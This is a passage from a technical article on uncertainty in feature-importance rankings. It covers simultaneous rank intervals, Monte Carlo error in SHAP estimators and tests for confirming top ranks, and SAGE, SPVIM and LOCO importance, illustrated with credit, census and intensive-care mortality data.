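The difference matters most to a reader who picks the top variables after seeing the results. A variable often comes top partly because its score was too high in that sample, so the reader is more likely to pick an interval that misses the variable's true rank. Simultaneous intervals remain valid after any such choice. The candidates for the top k places are all the variables whose intervals reach those places. In the example, variables 3 and 4 are candidates for first place, and variables 2, 3 and 4 for the top two. With at least 90% probability, such a list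 includes all the variables that truly belong in the top k.

The same reasoning applies to other rankings. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also uses Holm's correction to build rank intervals, but for language models.

### Results for the bike model

The table shows the scores from one sample of 50 records and another of 1,000, with the 90% simultaneous rank intervals for the smaller sample.

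| Variable | Score, 50 records | Rank interval, 50 records | Score, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | [7, 7] | 108.5 |
| Year | 44.8 | [6, 6] | 45.6 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | [4, 5] | 36.6 |
| Working day | 29.0 | [3, 5] | 25.2 |
| Month | 24.0 | [3, 4] | 22.6 |
| Weather | 10.9 | [2, 2] | 11.5 |
| Day | 5.7 | [1, 1] | 5.4 |

Fifty records were enough to determine the ranks of four variables. Hour's score was 20 rentals lower in the larger sample, but its lead was so large that its rank was never in doubt. The tests ranked month below temperature but could not rank working day relative to either, so hour, temperature, working day and month are all candidates for the top three places.

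The interval for temperature seems cautious. Temperature ranked third from the top in both of the common orderings, and so in at least 98.5% of the 1,000 samples, but its interval also includes fourth. An analyst with a single sample does not know how often the order would recur, and with the correction for 42 tests, each comparison needs strong evidence.

The sample of 1,000 records gave the same order. The gap between working day and month narrowed from 5.0 to 2.6 rentals, but with 20 times as many records, the standard error should be about 4.5 times smaller if the differences vary as much as before, so t would more than double.

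### Do the intervals cover the true ranks?

Checking coverage requires known true ranks, so Neuhof and Benjamini simulated scores under 486 combinations of settings, such as the number of variables, the noise and the correlations, and drew 100 samples for each combination.

They compared their intervals with a simple bootstrap, which resamples the cases, ranks the variables each time and gives the middle 90% of each variable's ranks. The bootstrap intervals did not maintain simultaneous coverage. The problem is worst when true scores are close or tied. Suppose two variables are exactly tied, but one leads by two standard errors in the sample. The resamples centre on that accidental lead and only about 2% reverse it, so the bootstrap gives a definite order where none exists. A single tied pair gets a false order in about 10% of samples. With ten unrelated tied pairs, at least one does in about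 65% of samples. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) describes the same weakness in rankings of schools, where drawing smaller bootstrap samples made the intervals 58% longer on average.

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, against a target of 90%. Coverage was just as high when they simulated the whole process, training tree models on 500,000 artificial cases and computing the scores with TreeSHAP. Intervals that cover more often than their target are called conservative, and they are wider than necessary. For one XGBoost model with 50 variables and no tied scores, the gap between the highest and lowest rank in a variable's interval averaged about 16 places, even with 1,000 cases.

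Part of this width comes from variables that hardly matter. In a test on real data with 118 variables, 31 had a score of zero, and each received the interval [1, 31]. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out such variables before making the comparisons. Holm's correction also adds width because it allows for any dependence among the tests. Neuhof and Benjamini also tried Min-P, which instead uses the bootstrap to estimate the dependence, and found it slightly more efficient when the simulated scores were correlated. Other tests, such as those in Goldwasser and Hooker's *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2025), concentrate on the top of the ranking.

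### When rare cases dominate the average

The intervals failed in one simulation with 30 variables and a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Some variables had small SHAP values for most cases and very large ones for a few. The table shows how often all 30 intervals covered the true ranks, again with a target of 90%.

| Cases explained | Holm | Min-P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
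| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

With such long-tailed values, a few rare cases largely determine the average, and a t-test can be badly wrong if the sample has too few or too many of them. Neuhof and Benjamini traced errors to two variables with almost identical true scores and extremely long tails. The reason coverage fell as the samples grew is less clear. A random forest's outputs are bounded, so the t-test should eventually become accurate. If the ranks treated as true were also estimated from a large but finite sample, errors in those ranks may have contributed.

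For such data, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test, which extreme values affect less. However, a test based on medians or trimmed averages may rank the variables by something other than mean absolute SHAP, and the extreme values may be the important ones. In a model of mortality built from 14,407 people's health records, Lundberg and colleagues found that many medical measurements had long tails, so a measurement with a low overall score could be extremely important for a few people. Averaging hides this because a variable that moves every prediction by 1 point gets the same score as one that moves 1% of predictions by 100 points.

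### One model or many

Rank intervals from one fixed model apply only to that model, however many cases the analyst explains. They also leave out uncertainty in the model's leaf values, each of which is estimated from a limited number of training cases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines how far the SHAP values could move if the leaf values changed. The intervals do not apply to the true regression function in the population either, for which Whitehouse and colleagues developed separate methods.

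Neuhof and Benjamini adapted their method to differences between training samples, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They repeatedly drew 3,000 training cases and fitted a random forest to each sample. For each model they measured permutation importance, the increase in loss from shuffling one variable's values. Each row of the table represented a model instead of a case, and all the models shared one explanation set of 600 people. With ten models, some ranks remained uncertain, even though the models had similar accuracy, about 88%.

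These intervals are for a variable's average importance over retrained models, not its importance in the next model. Training 40 models instead of ten would roughly halve the standard error of the average, but individual models would still differ just as much. The dataset also has only 6,172 records, so the training samples overlap heavily, and the models probably vary less than they would if each were trained on entirely new data.

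*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, a 2025 study of credit card default, compared the SHAP rankings of 100 trained models. The top variable ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. The ranks of the variables at the bottom were also stable, but those in the middle varied much more.

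## Credit and census data: errors from approximate computation

TreeSHAP returns the same scores on every run, but it works only for models built from trees. For a neural network, the exact formula requires v(S) for all 2^d subsets of the d variables. That is about a million subsets for the German credit data, a benchmark with 20 variables on 1,000 loan applicants, and more than a billion for a breast cancer dataset with 30 variables.

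Newer exact methods are raising this limit. *Verified SHAP* (2026) took about five minutes to compute exact values for a neural network with 25 variables, but did not obtain exact values with 27. Most software instead samples the sets at random, so the variable ranking for the same person can change from run to run.

### Shapley sampling

The simplest estimator, Shapley sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value. To score variable j for one person, the computer:

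1. puts the variables in a random order
2. takes the set S of variables that come before j
3. calculates the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)
4. repeats this n times and averages the results

The average is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many runs. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n contributions.

Suppose that for one loan applicant the true SHAP values are 5.0 percentage points for savings and 4.5 for the length of the loan, and each variable's contributions have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 contributions per variable, each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and the gap between them has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points. The true gap is 0.5 points, so about 36% of runs put the two variables in the wrong order. With 10,000 contributions per variable, the order is wrong in about one run in 5,000.

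### KernelSHAP

Shapley sampling uses each contribution to score just one variable. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses every set it evaluates to score all the variables at once. It looks for numbers β₁ to β_d, one per variable, that predict the payoff of a set by simple addition. The numbers must add up to v(all variables) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and they minimise:

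Σ μ(S) × [v(∅) + Σ β_i − v(S)]², with μ(S) = (d − 1) / (C × |S| × (d − |S|))

The first sum runs over all sets except the empty and full ones, and the second runs over the variables in S. C is the number of sets the same size as S. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

Owen's game, in which three players divide $15 million, shows this on a small scale. All six sets of one or two players have the same weight. The Shapley values are $4.5 million, $5 million and $5.5 million, so they predict $9.5 million for players 1 and 2 together, who actually earn $9 million. The squared errors over the six sets add up to 4, compared with 5 for an equal split, and no other division of the $15 million has a total below 4.

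KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a random sample of sets, drawn with probabilities proportional to μ(S). With 20 variables, it is about five times as likely to draw a set of one variable as a set of ten.

The resulting estimates have no simple formula for their standard error. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) found in experiments that the estimates' bias is negligible and that their variance (the squared standard error) falls in proportion to 1/n. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but on the German credit data it needed over 1,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

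Covert and Lee made KernelSHAP much faster with a simpler change. They paired every sampled set of variables with its complement, the set of all the other variables. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed about 7 times as many samples on records from a Portuguese bank, 13 times as many on census data and 14 times as many on German credit. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of two parts, one that stays the same when a set is swapped for its complement and one that changes sign. Only the part that changes sign affects the Shapley values, and pairing stops the other part from adding noise.

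### Control variates

Another way to reduce the noise is to measure it on a similar problem with a known answer. In this technique, called control variates, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, approximate the model around one person's inputs by a quadratic function. Under marginal removal, a short formula gives the exact Shapley values of this function. The computer then estimates Shapley values for both the model and the approximation, using the same random sets:

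adjusted estimate = estimate for the model − c × (estimate for the approximation − its exact value)

Suppose the sampled sets give an estimate of 0.24 for the approximation, whose exact value is 0.20. The same sets have probably raised the model's estimate too, so with c = 1 we subtract the 0.04 error, and an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.26. The best c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the approximation's estimate. It multiplies the variance of the model's estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates, so a correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance.

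Goldwasser and Hooker reduced the variance by at least 90% for one variable in the bank data, "Prev Days". The model was a logistic regression, and they used Shapley sampling with marginal removal. With the adjustment, 100 sampled sets gave about the same variance as 1,000 without it. They chose this variable because it had the highest Shapley value. The reduction was smaller in most other settings. The table shows the typical reduction for the five highest-scoring variables, averaged over 40 people, again with Shapley sampling.

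| Model | Removal | Bank | Census | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Marginal | 76% | 33% | 83% |
| Logistic regression | Conditional | 67% | 71% | 85% |
| Neural network | Marginal | 8% | 4% | 55% |
| Neural network | Conditional | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Random forest | Marginal | 18% | 4% | 15% |
| Random forest | Conditional | 6% | 2% | 24% |

The gain depends on how closely the approximation follows the model. A logistic regression's output changes smoothly, but a neural network's can change steeply, which may explain why the quadratic function helped so little on the bank and census data. For conditional removal, Goldwasser and Hooker used a linear approximation and treated the variables as jointly normal. A random forest's output changes in steps, so it has no useful derivatives, and they had to build the approximation from its outputs at widely spaced inputs.

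The adjustment also made rankings steadier. For a neural network on the German credit data, it reduced the total number of places that variables moved between two runs of KernelSHAP from an average of about 60 to about 20.

### Testing the variable that came first

More precise estimates make a wrong order less likely, but they don't show whether the top-ranked variable belongs there. Neuhof and Benjamini's method could test this, but with 20 variables it would need a Holm correction for 380 tests. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) need a far smaller correction because they test only the top-ranked variable and account for its having been chosen because it ranked first.

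Suppose two variables have the same true score. One of them will come out ahead by chance, and the analyst will test that one. Given that it is ahead, a lead of at least a certain size is twice as likely as it would be for a variable chosen in advance. The test therefore doubles the usual one-sided p-value. For each rival j:

z_j = (leader's score − j's score) / √(SE_leader² + SE_j²)

Here SE is the standard error of a score. The p-value is twice the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the smallest z_j. Sood (2025) proved in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* that the test takes this simple form when the estimates are independent.

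If the top-ranked variable scores 0.30 and the second 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.02, then z is 1.77 and the p-value is 0.077, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level. An ordinary one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.039 and wrongly lead to the conclusion that it is.

The rival with the smallest z is not always the runner-up. In *Gaussian Rank Verification*, Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025) describe a case in which the truly best of five candidates has a very noisy score and ranks below third by chance. Comparing the leader with the runner-up gives a p-value of 0.000000002, while the full test gives 0.42. In this example, an analyst who tested the leader only against the runner-up at the 5% level would confirm a false leader at least 34.4% of the time.

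If the top-ranked variable passes, the analyst tests the second variable against all those below it, then the third, and stops at the first failure. The chance that any confirmed rank is wrong stays at or below the chosen level without further correction. Each claim includes the earlier ones, since the top three can be in the right order only if the top two are, so any error must begin with the first false claim.

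If the order within the top K doesn't matter, the analyst can test each of the top K variables against every variable outside the top K. The set is confirmed if all these tests succeed.

### Sampling until the order is settled

If a test finds no significant difference between two variables, the analyst can draw more sets and test again. But repeating an ordinary test until it finds a difference raises the false-positive rate. When two variables are tied, an analyst who runs a single test at the 5% level will wrongly rank one above the other 5% of the time. If the analyst tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false result becomes almost certain.

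Goldwasser and Hooker offer two procedures for continued sampling. SPRT-SHAP combines KernelSHAP with a version of Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. After every 1,000 sets, it calculates how much more probable the data are if the leading feature is truly ahead than if it is not. With an error limit of 10%, this ratio must reach 8. For two features close in importance, that requires a lead of about 2.35 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

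Wald's guarantee applies when the size of the true lead under the alternative hypothesis is fixed in advance. Goldwasser and Hooker instead set it to the observed lead, which favours the alternative. With enough sampling, a tie could then still produce a false leader, although they stop after 50,000 sets.

StableSHAP uses Shapley sampling, which scores each variable separately. It starts with 100 contributions per variable and applies the ordinary test. If the test can't separate two variables, StableSHAP discards the data for both and draws new samples large enough to make a gap of the observed size significant. In the loan example, with an observed gap of 0.5 points and a 10% error limit, each variable would need about 2,165 contributions.

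This directs computation to the variables that need it. For one person in the census data, marital status led by so much that StableSHAP never went beyond the first 100 contributions for it, while occupation, which was noisier, often needed more. Discarding the old samples makes each test independent of the last, but it does not fully solve the stopping problem. Five independent tests of two tied variables at the 10% level would still produce at least one false leader 41% of the time.

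### Error rates on five datasets

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the methods on census, bank and German credit records and two breast cancer datasets, each with 12 to 30 variables. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, picked 30 cases and ranked the variables for each case by the size of their SHAP values. They repeated every calculation 50 times. They counted a run as an error if it confirmed a wrong rank or a wrong top set, and as correct if it confirmed nothing.

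The table shows the highest error rate for any single case in the five datasets. The first two columns are for tests run after a fixed amount of sampling.

| Error limit | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | not tried | not tried |
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% | 20% | 8% |

No error rate exceeded its limit. This is strong evidence for the two fixed-sample columns, since even the worst of the 30 cases stayed below the limit. Exact rankings were not available, so the experiments used the most common ranking over the 50 runs as the truth. That ranking could be wrong for near ties, but the tests seldom confirm an order between variables that close.

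The results for StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP are weaker evidence because they include only cases where the procedure reached a conclusion in at least 90% of runs, which leaves out many of the close contests where repeated testing is most likely to go wrong. The trade-off for SPRT-SHAP's low error rates was that it often failed to finish. With a 10% limit, it did not settle the order of the top five variables in enough runs to give a reportable result for any dataset.

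On the German credit data, the step-by-step test tended to confirm more top ranks than Holm-based comparisons of all pairs. It still confirmed a median of only one rank at the 5% level and two at the 20% level, and never more than six. The Holm-based method is broader, giving an interval for every variable, so it needs more evidence.

For more than a quarter of the applicants, the test could not confirm even the first rank at the 5% level. Each run used 2,088 sets, the default in the SHAP software. A lender that used this default to tell applicants the main reason for a decision therefore often could not be sure that another run would give the same reason. Unlike uncertainty from limited training records, this uncertainty shrinks if the computation runs for longer.

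### Independence and normality

The test assumes that the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Shapley sampling produces independent estimates because it draws separate sets for each variable. KernelSHAP does not, because it uses the same sets for all variables and forces the estimates to add up to a fixed total, so if one estimate is too high, others must be too low.

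The effect is usually small. If 20 estimates are equally noisy, their average correlation is −1/19, and the standard error of the typical gap between two of them is about 2.6% larger than the test assumes. Individual pairs can be more strongly correlated, but KernelSHAP's error rates suggest that this did little harm.

Goldwasser and Hooker found no way to allow for correlation without an assumption they considered at least as doubtful as independence. Sood's test solves this problem for the top-ranked variable and the set of top K variables, because it works for any known pattern of correlation. The analyst can estimate that pattern by bootstrapping the sampled sets. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) introduces bootstrap methods for a version of KernelSHAP that never draws the same set twice.

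The estimates are approximately normally distributed when they average over many sets, and 2,088 is usually enough. StableSHAP's initial 100 contributions may be too few for a variable that matters only in rare combinations. If a large contribution occurs in 1% of orders, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 draws will include it. Both the score and its standard error will then be too low, and the test's results will seem more certain than they are.

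Ranking variables by absolute value causes a smaller problem, because the absolute value of a normal estimate is not normal. Goldwasser and Hooker reverse the sign of negative estimates and treat the result as normal. This is reasonable for the top variables, whose scores are usually far from zero.

### Cheaper estimates

Recent estimators extend the idea behind control variates. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) train a second model to predict v(S) from the sampled sets. If this model consists of decision trees, they can calculate its Shapley values exactly and use further samples to correct for the difference between its predictions and the true payoffs. The method needs no derivatives, so it avoids the problem that control variates had with random forests. Its error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's.

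*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many estimators, including KernelSHAP, rely on an approximation of v(S), even if only implicitly, and that their error depends mainly on how far the approximation is from the true payoffs and on how they sample the sets. KernelSHAP's approximation is additive, so it misses interactions between variables. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression, which improves accuracy but is slow with many variables.

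Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP keeps only the interactions that can affect the Shapley values. They compared it with other estimators, allowing each about 100 evaluations of v(S) per variable. The table shows the mean squared error of three of the other estimators, divided by OddSHAP's. Permutation sampling is a form of Shapley sampling that uses each random order to score all the variables, and LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP.

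| Estimator | Cancer data, 30 variables | Health survey, 79 variables | Crime data, 101 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 26 | 60 | 21 |
| LeverageSHAP | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Witter and colleagues' method | 71 | 4 | 4 |

OddSHAP was not the most accurate on every task, and its advantage appears mainly with larger samples. On the cancer data, however, permutation sampling would need about 26 times as many evaluations to match it, because the squared error of permutation sampling falls only in inverse proportion to the number of evaluations. Savings of this size would let an analyst settle many close rankings with the same number of evaluations that now leaves them unresolved, although two variables with exactly equal scores would stay tied no matter how many evaluations were run.

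## Deaths in intensive care: importance as a gain in accuracy

A hospital that wants to predict which intensive-care patients will die must decide what to measure. SHAP values show which measurements move a model's predictions. SAGE and SPVIM, two methods from 2020, instead score variables by the accuracy they add. SAGE does this for one fitted model, while SPVIM does it for the best prediction any model could make.

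### A fair coin and an irrelevant variable

Suppose a model predicts the toss of a fair coin, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails, from an unrelated variable that is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The model picked up a chance pattern in its training data, so it predicts 0.6 when the variable is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. The average prediction is 0.5, so every SHAP value is +0.1 or −0.1, and the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1.

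Without the variable, the model would always predict 0.5, with a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. With the variable, it misses by 0.4 half the time and by 0.6 the other half, so its average squared error is ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.26. The SAGE value is the reduction in error, 0.25 − 0.26 = −0.01, which is negative because the model relies on the variable and predicts worse as a result.

Suppose the coin does depend on the variable, landing heads 60% of the time when the variable is 1 and 40% when it is 0. The same model has a squared error of 0.24. Its mean absolute SHAP is still 0.1, but its SAGE value rises to +0.01.

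### How SAGE works

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) with this value function:

v(S) = average loss of the model's mean prediction − average loss of its prediction from S

The prediction from S is the model's expected output given the variables in S, so the definition uses conditional removal. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the SAGE values add up to the full model's improvement over its own mean prediction.

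Covert and colleagues chose conditional removal because it keeps predictions optimal when features are removed. Under squared error, if the full model makes the best possible predictions, its expected output given the features in S is the best possible prediction from those features. But their algorithm uses marginal removal, which is easier to compute. As with SHAP, a sensitive attribute can then score zero even if the model relies on a proxy for it.

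To estimate the scores, the computer:

1. picks a case at random from the data and puts the variables in a random order
2. calculates the loss of the mean prediction for that case
3. reveals the variables one at a time, each time filling in the hidden ones from other cases, averaging the model's outputs and recalculating the loss
4. credits each variable with the drop in loss when it was revealed
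5. repeats this n times and averages each variable's credits

In the example with the unrelated coin, the variable's credit is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 in half the rounds and 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 in the other half. The standard deviation of these credits is 0.1, so after 10,000 rounds the standard error is 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001, and a typical 95% interval runs from −0.012 to −0.008. Covert and colleagues stop adding rounds when the largest standard error is below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

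An analyst could get the same scores by averaging the Shapley values of the loss over every case. In a comparison by Covert and colleagues, this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs, because it calculates precise values for each case before moving on to the next.

SAGE's interval reflects only the random choice of cases and orders within one dataset. For the German credit data, Covert and colleagues calculated the scores on 100 held-out applicants. More rounds could make the interval arbitrarily narrow, but 100 applicants would still be a small sample of all borrowers. The interval also omits uncertainty about the fitted model. A method discussed later addresses this by pooling SAGE values over many models. Whitehouse and colleagues call the argument for SAGE's intervals heuristic. Software such as *xplainfi* (2026) offers both marginal and conditional SAGE, and its developers call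 for more ways to calculate intervals.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE scores by retraining models on thousands of random sets of variables and measuring how well the sum of each set's scores correlated with the retrained model's performance. The correlation was 0.99 for the Portuguese bank data, 0.96 for German credit and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. On German credit, scores from retraining without one variable at a time reached only 0.26, but scores from shuffling one variable at a time did as well as SAGE.

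SAGE can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month codes in the bank's test data by one, the SAGE value for month fell well below its normal level, because the model still used month and the wrong codes made its predictions less accurate.

### The best attainable prediction

The Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure (SPVIM) is defined on the population, without reference to a fitted model. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines v(S) as the highest accuracy that any prediction rule could reach in the population using only the variables in S. Accuracy can mean the share of variance explained (R²), the share of correct classifications or another such measure.

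For the unrelated coin, the best prediction is 0.5 with or without the variable, so its SPVIM is zero. The table compares the three scores, with accuracy measured by the reduction in squared error.

| Score | Coin unrelated to the variable | Coin related to the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SAGE | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| SPVIM | 0 | 0.01 |

SAGE and SPVIM agree for the related coin because the model happens to make the best possible predictions. In general, conditional SAGE approaches SPVIM as the model improves. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the remaining error depends on how far the model's accuracy falls short of the best attainable. SAGE's standard error does not reflect this shortfall.

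Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulated outcomes that depended on products of variables. They compared the top variables in each SAGE ranking with the variables whose true Shapley importance was positive. For the better models, about 92% to 96% of the top variables had positive true importance, compared with 36% for a linear model, which cannot represent products.

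### Fitting a model for each set

Estimating SPVIM by brute force would require a separate model for every set of variables. With 37 variables, as in the intensive-care study, there are about 137 billion sets. Williamson and Feng instead use a sample:

1. Draw m = γn sets at random, where n is the number of patients and γ is a constant of at least 1. The probabilities are essentially those of KernelSHAP, which favour very small and very large sets.
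2. Fit a prediction model for each set drawn, using only its variables, as well as for the empty and full sets.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on patients it was not trained on. With five-fold cross-fitting, the computer divides the patients into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test.
4. Find the scores, one per variable, whose sums best match the accuracies of the sets. This is a weighted regression with the constraint that all the scores add up to the full model's gain over a model with no variables.

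KernelSHAP solves almost the same regression, but it obtains each payoff by querying a fixed model. Here, each payoff is estimated from a limited number of patients, so more computation cannot remove all the error.

### Combining two sources of error

Williamson and Feng proved that, in large samples, the errors from the data and from sampling the sets simply add up:

variance of a score ≈ (D + Q/γ) / n

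D measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of patients, and Q measures how much it would vary with different sets. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Suppose D and Q are both 0.36 and there are 4,000 patients. Drawing one set per patient gives a standard error of √(0.72/4,000) = 0.0134. Drawing two per patient reduces it to 0.0116, but drawing more sets can never reduce it below 0.0095, the part due to the patients, so a number of sets proportional to the sample size is enough. According to R Documentation's *Shapley Population Variable Importance Measure (SPVIM) Estimates and Inference*, the R version of the software reports the two contributions separately, so an analyst can see whether more sets would help.

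The interval also requires the gap between the fitted models' predictions and the best possible ones to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows. This condition is fairly lenient because a typical gap of size e raises the squared error by only e². With 10,000 patients, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and a gap of that size lowers accuracy by 0.01, about the same as the random error, which is on the scale of 1/√n. Smaller gaps therefore have little effect on the interval. Prediction errors are not squared in this way for mean absolute SHAP, which needs its own correction.

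### Testing for zero importance

The ordinary interval fails for a variable that adds nothing. The best predictions are the same with or without it, so random differences between patients cancel out and D is zero. The part of the standard error due to the sets also shrinks as the computer draws more of them. The calculated standard error can then become so small that minor errors in the fitted models look like real effects.

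Williamson and Feng solve this by splitting the patients into two groups. They use one group to estimate the sum of the variable's importance and the accuracy of a model with no variables. They use the other group to estimate the no-variable accuracy alone, then subtract it from the sum. Because the two estimates come from different patients, their random errors no longer cancel, and the standard error stays above zero.

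The drawback is a less sensitive test. If 85% of patients survive, predicting survival for everyone has an accuracy (the share of correct predictions) of 85%. In a group of 2,000 patients, the standard error of that estimate is 0.8 percentage points, so it would be hard to detect a variable that adds only half a percentage point. An analyst can also test whether a variable's importance exceeds some small threshold, since a tiny but real contribution may not justify measuring the variable.

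### Coverage and power

Williamson and Feng checked the method on simulated data with 200 variables. Three determined the outcome, apart from random noise. Four others had no effect of their own but were correlated with one of the three, and the remaining 193 were irrelevant. The table shows the true importances as shares of the outcome's variance.

| Variable with a direct effect | Its importance | Correlated variables | Correlation | Importance of each correlated variable |
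|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.19 | X11 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| X3 | 0.29 | X12, X13 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| X5 | 0.23 | X14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

They generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes, from 500 to 4,000 cases, drew two sets per case, and fitted boosted trees, collections of small decision trees built one after another. The coverage of the 95% intervals rose to its target as the samples grew, so the intervals are least trustworthy for the smallest samples. Coverage reached the target even though boosted trees do not necessarily meet the condition on how fast the models must improve, which suggests that meeting it approximately may be enough.

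The test wrongly declared an irrelevant variable important in about 5% of datasets, as intended. It almost always detected the three variables with direct effects but often missed the correlated variables, especially in small samples. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a variable carries no information.

The SPVIM estimates also matched the order of importance given by the true SPVIM values better than mean absolute SHAP did, but mean absolute SHAP is not designed to estimate those values.

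### Predicting deaths in hospital

Williamson and Feng's mortality study used 4,000 records from MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care stays. The outcome was death in hospital. They started with five facts recorded at admission and 15 kinds of measurement from the first 48 hours, each summarised by its minimum, mean and maximum. After they dropped variables missing for more than 30% of patients, 37 remained: age, gender, weight, type of admission, and three summaries each of 11 measurements, including heart rate, temperature and urine output.

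They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They ran the whole analysis twice, once with boosted trees and once with groups of five neural networks, and each run took about two hours.

With both trees and neural networks, the most important variable came from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness. It was the scale's mean with trees and its maximum with neural networks. This is medically plausible, since the scale also carries the most weight in SAPS, an established score of mortality risk. But Williamson and Feng warn against interpreting the importance scores causally.

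They describe the 95% intervals as "quite wide". Each interval also applies to only one variable, unlike Neuhof and Benjamini's simultaneous rank intervals, so the intervals don't reliably establish the order of the lower-ranked variables.

Williamson and Feng report fitting models for only 119 different sets of variables, which they attribute to the same small and large sets coming up repeatedly. But with 37 variables, 4,000 draws with the probabilities in the paper should produce about 3,000 different sets. The study appears to have used either far fewer draws than patients or different probabilities. The simulations used two draws per case, so their good coverage may not carry over to this study.

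### Agreement between algorithms

Because SPVIM does not depend on the model, trees and neural networks should produce similar rankings. Williamson and Feng compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of variable pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They did the same for mean absolute SHAP and for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

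| Score | Kendall's tau, trees and networks | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SPVIM | 0.71 | 86% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.37 | 69% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 70% |

Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes for SPVIM, which is fair if the goal is to learn which measurements carry information about mortality. Their conclusion does not show that the SHAP scores are wrong. Two equally accurate models can rely on different variables, and an auditor of one model needs to know which variables that model uses. Agreement between the two SPVIM rankings does not prove that they are accurate, since both come from the same 4,000 patients.

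They also object that SHAP and LIME gave very different scores to the minimum, mean and maximum of the same measurement, although these are highly correlated. But a fitted model may well use one of the three and ignore the others, and unequal scores would then describe it correctly. SPVIM gave the three more similar scores because each can largely replace the others.

### The objection from correlation

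Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) criticise this sharing of credit in *Feature Importance*. They compare Shapley importance with LOCO (leave out covariates), the accuracy lost when an analyst drops one variable and refits the model on the rest. They argue that correlation distorts both, and that Shapley importance is much harder to compute and interpret than LOCO.

LOCO and Shapley importance can both make a variable look unimportant even when it is the only one in the formula for the outcome. Suppose ten variables are identical, each with a variance of 1, and the outcome is the first variable plus noise. LOCO gives the first variable a score of 0 because the other nine can replace it. Shapley importance divides the explained variance of 1 equally among the ten, so the first variable gets 0.1.

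If the outcome is instead the sum of the other nine plus noise, the explained variance is 9² = 81. The first variable is not in the formula, but its Shapley importance is 8.1. (Verdinelli and Wasserman's own formula would give 100, which cannot be right, because the ten equal shares must add up to 81.)

They also question the axioms. Shapley's rule counts a variable's contribution to every possible set of variables, though most sets make poor models that nobody would use. Efficiency requires the scores to add up, but there may be no natural way to divide credit among variables that interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in error from dropping the variable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley scores are nonzero for so many variables that the list of important ones becomes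 unmanageable.

### Normalised LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the variance left in a variable after predicting it from the others. In a linear model, this gives the square of the variable's coefficient, however strongly the variable is correlated with the others.

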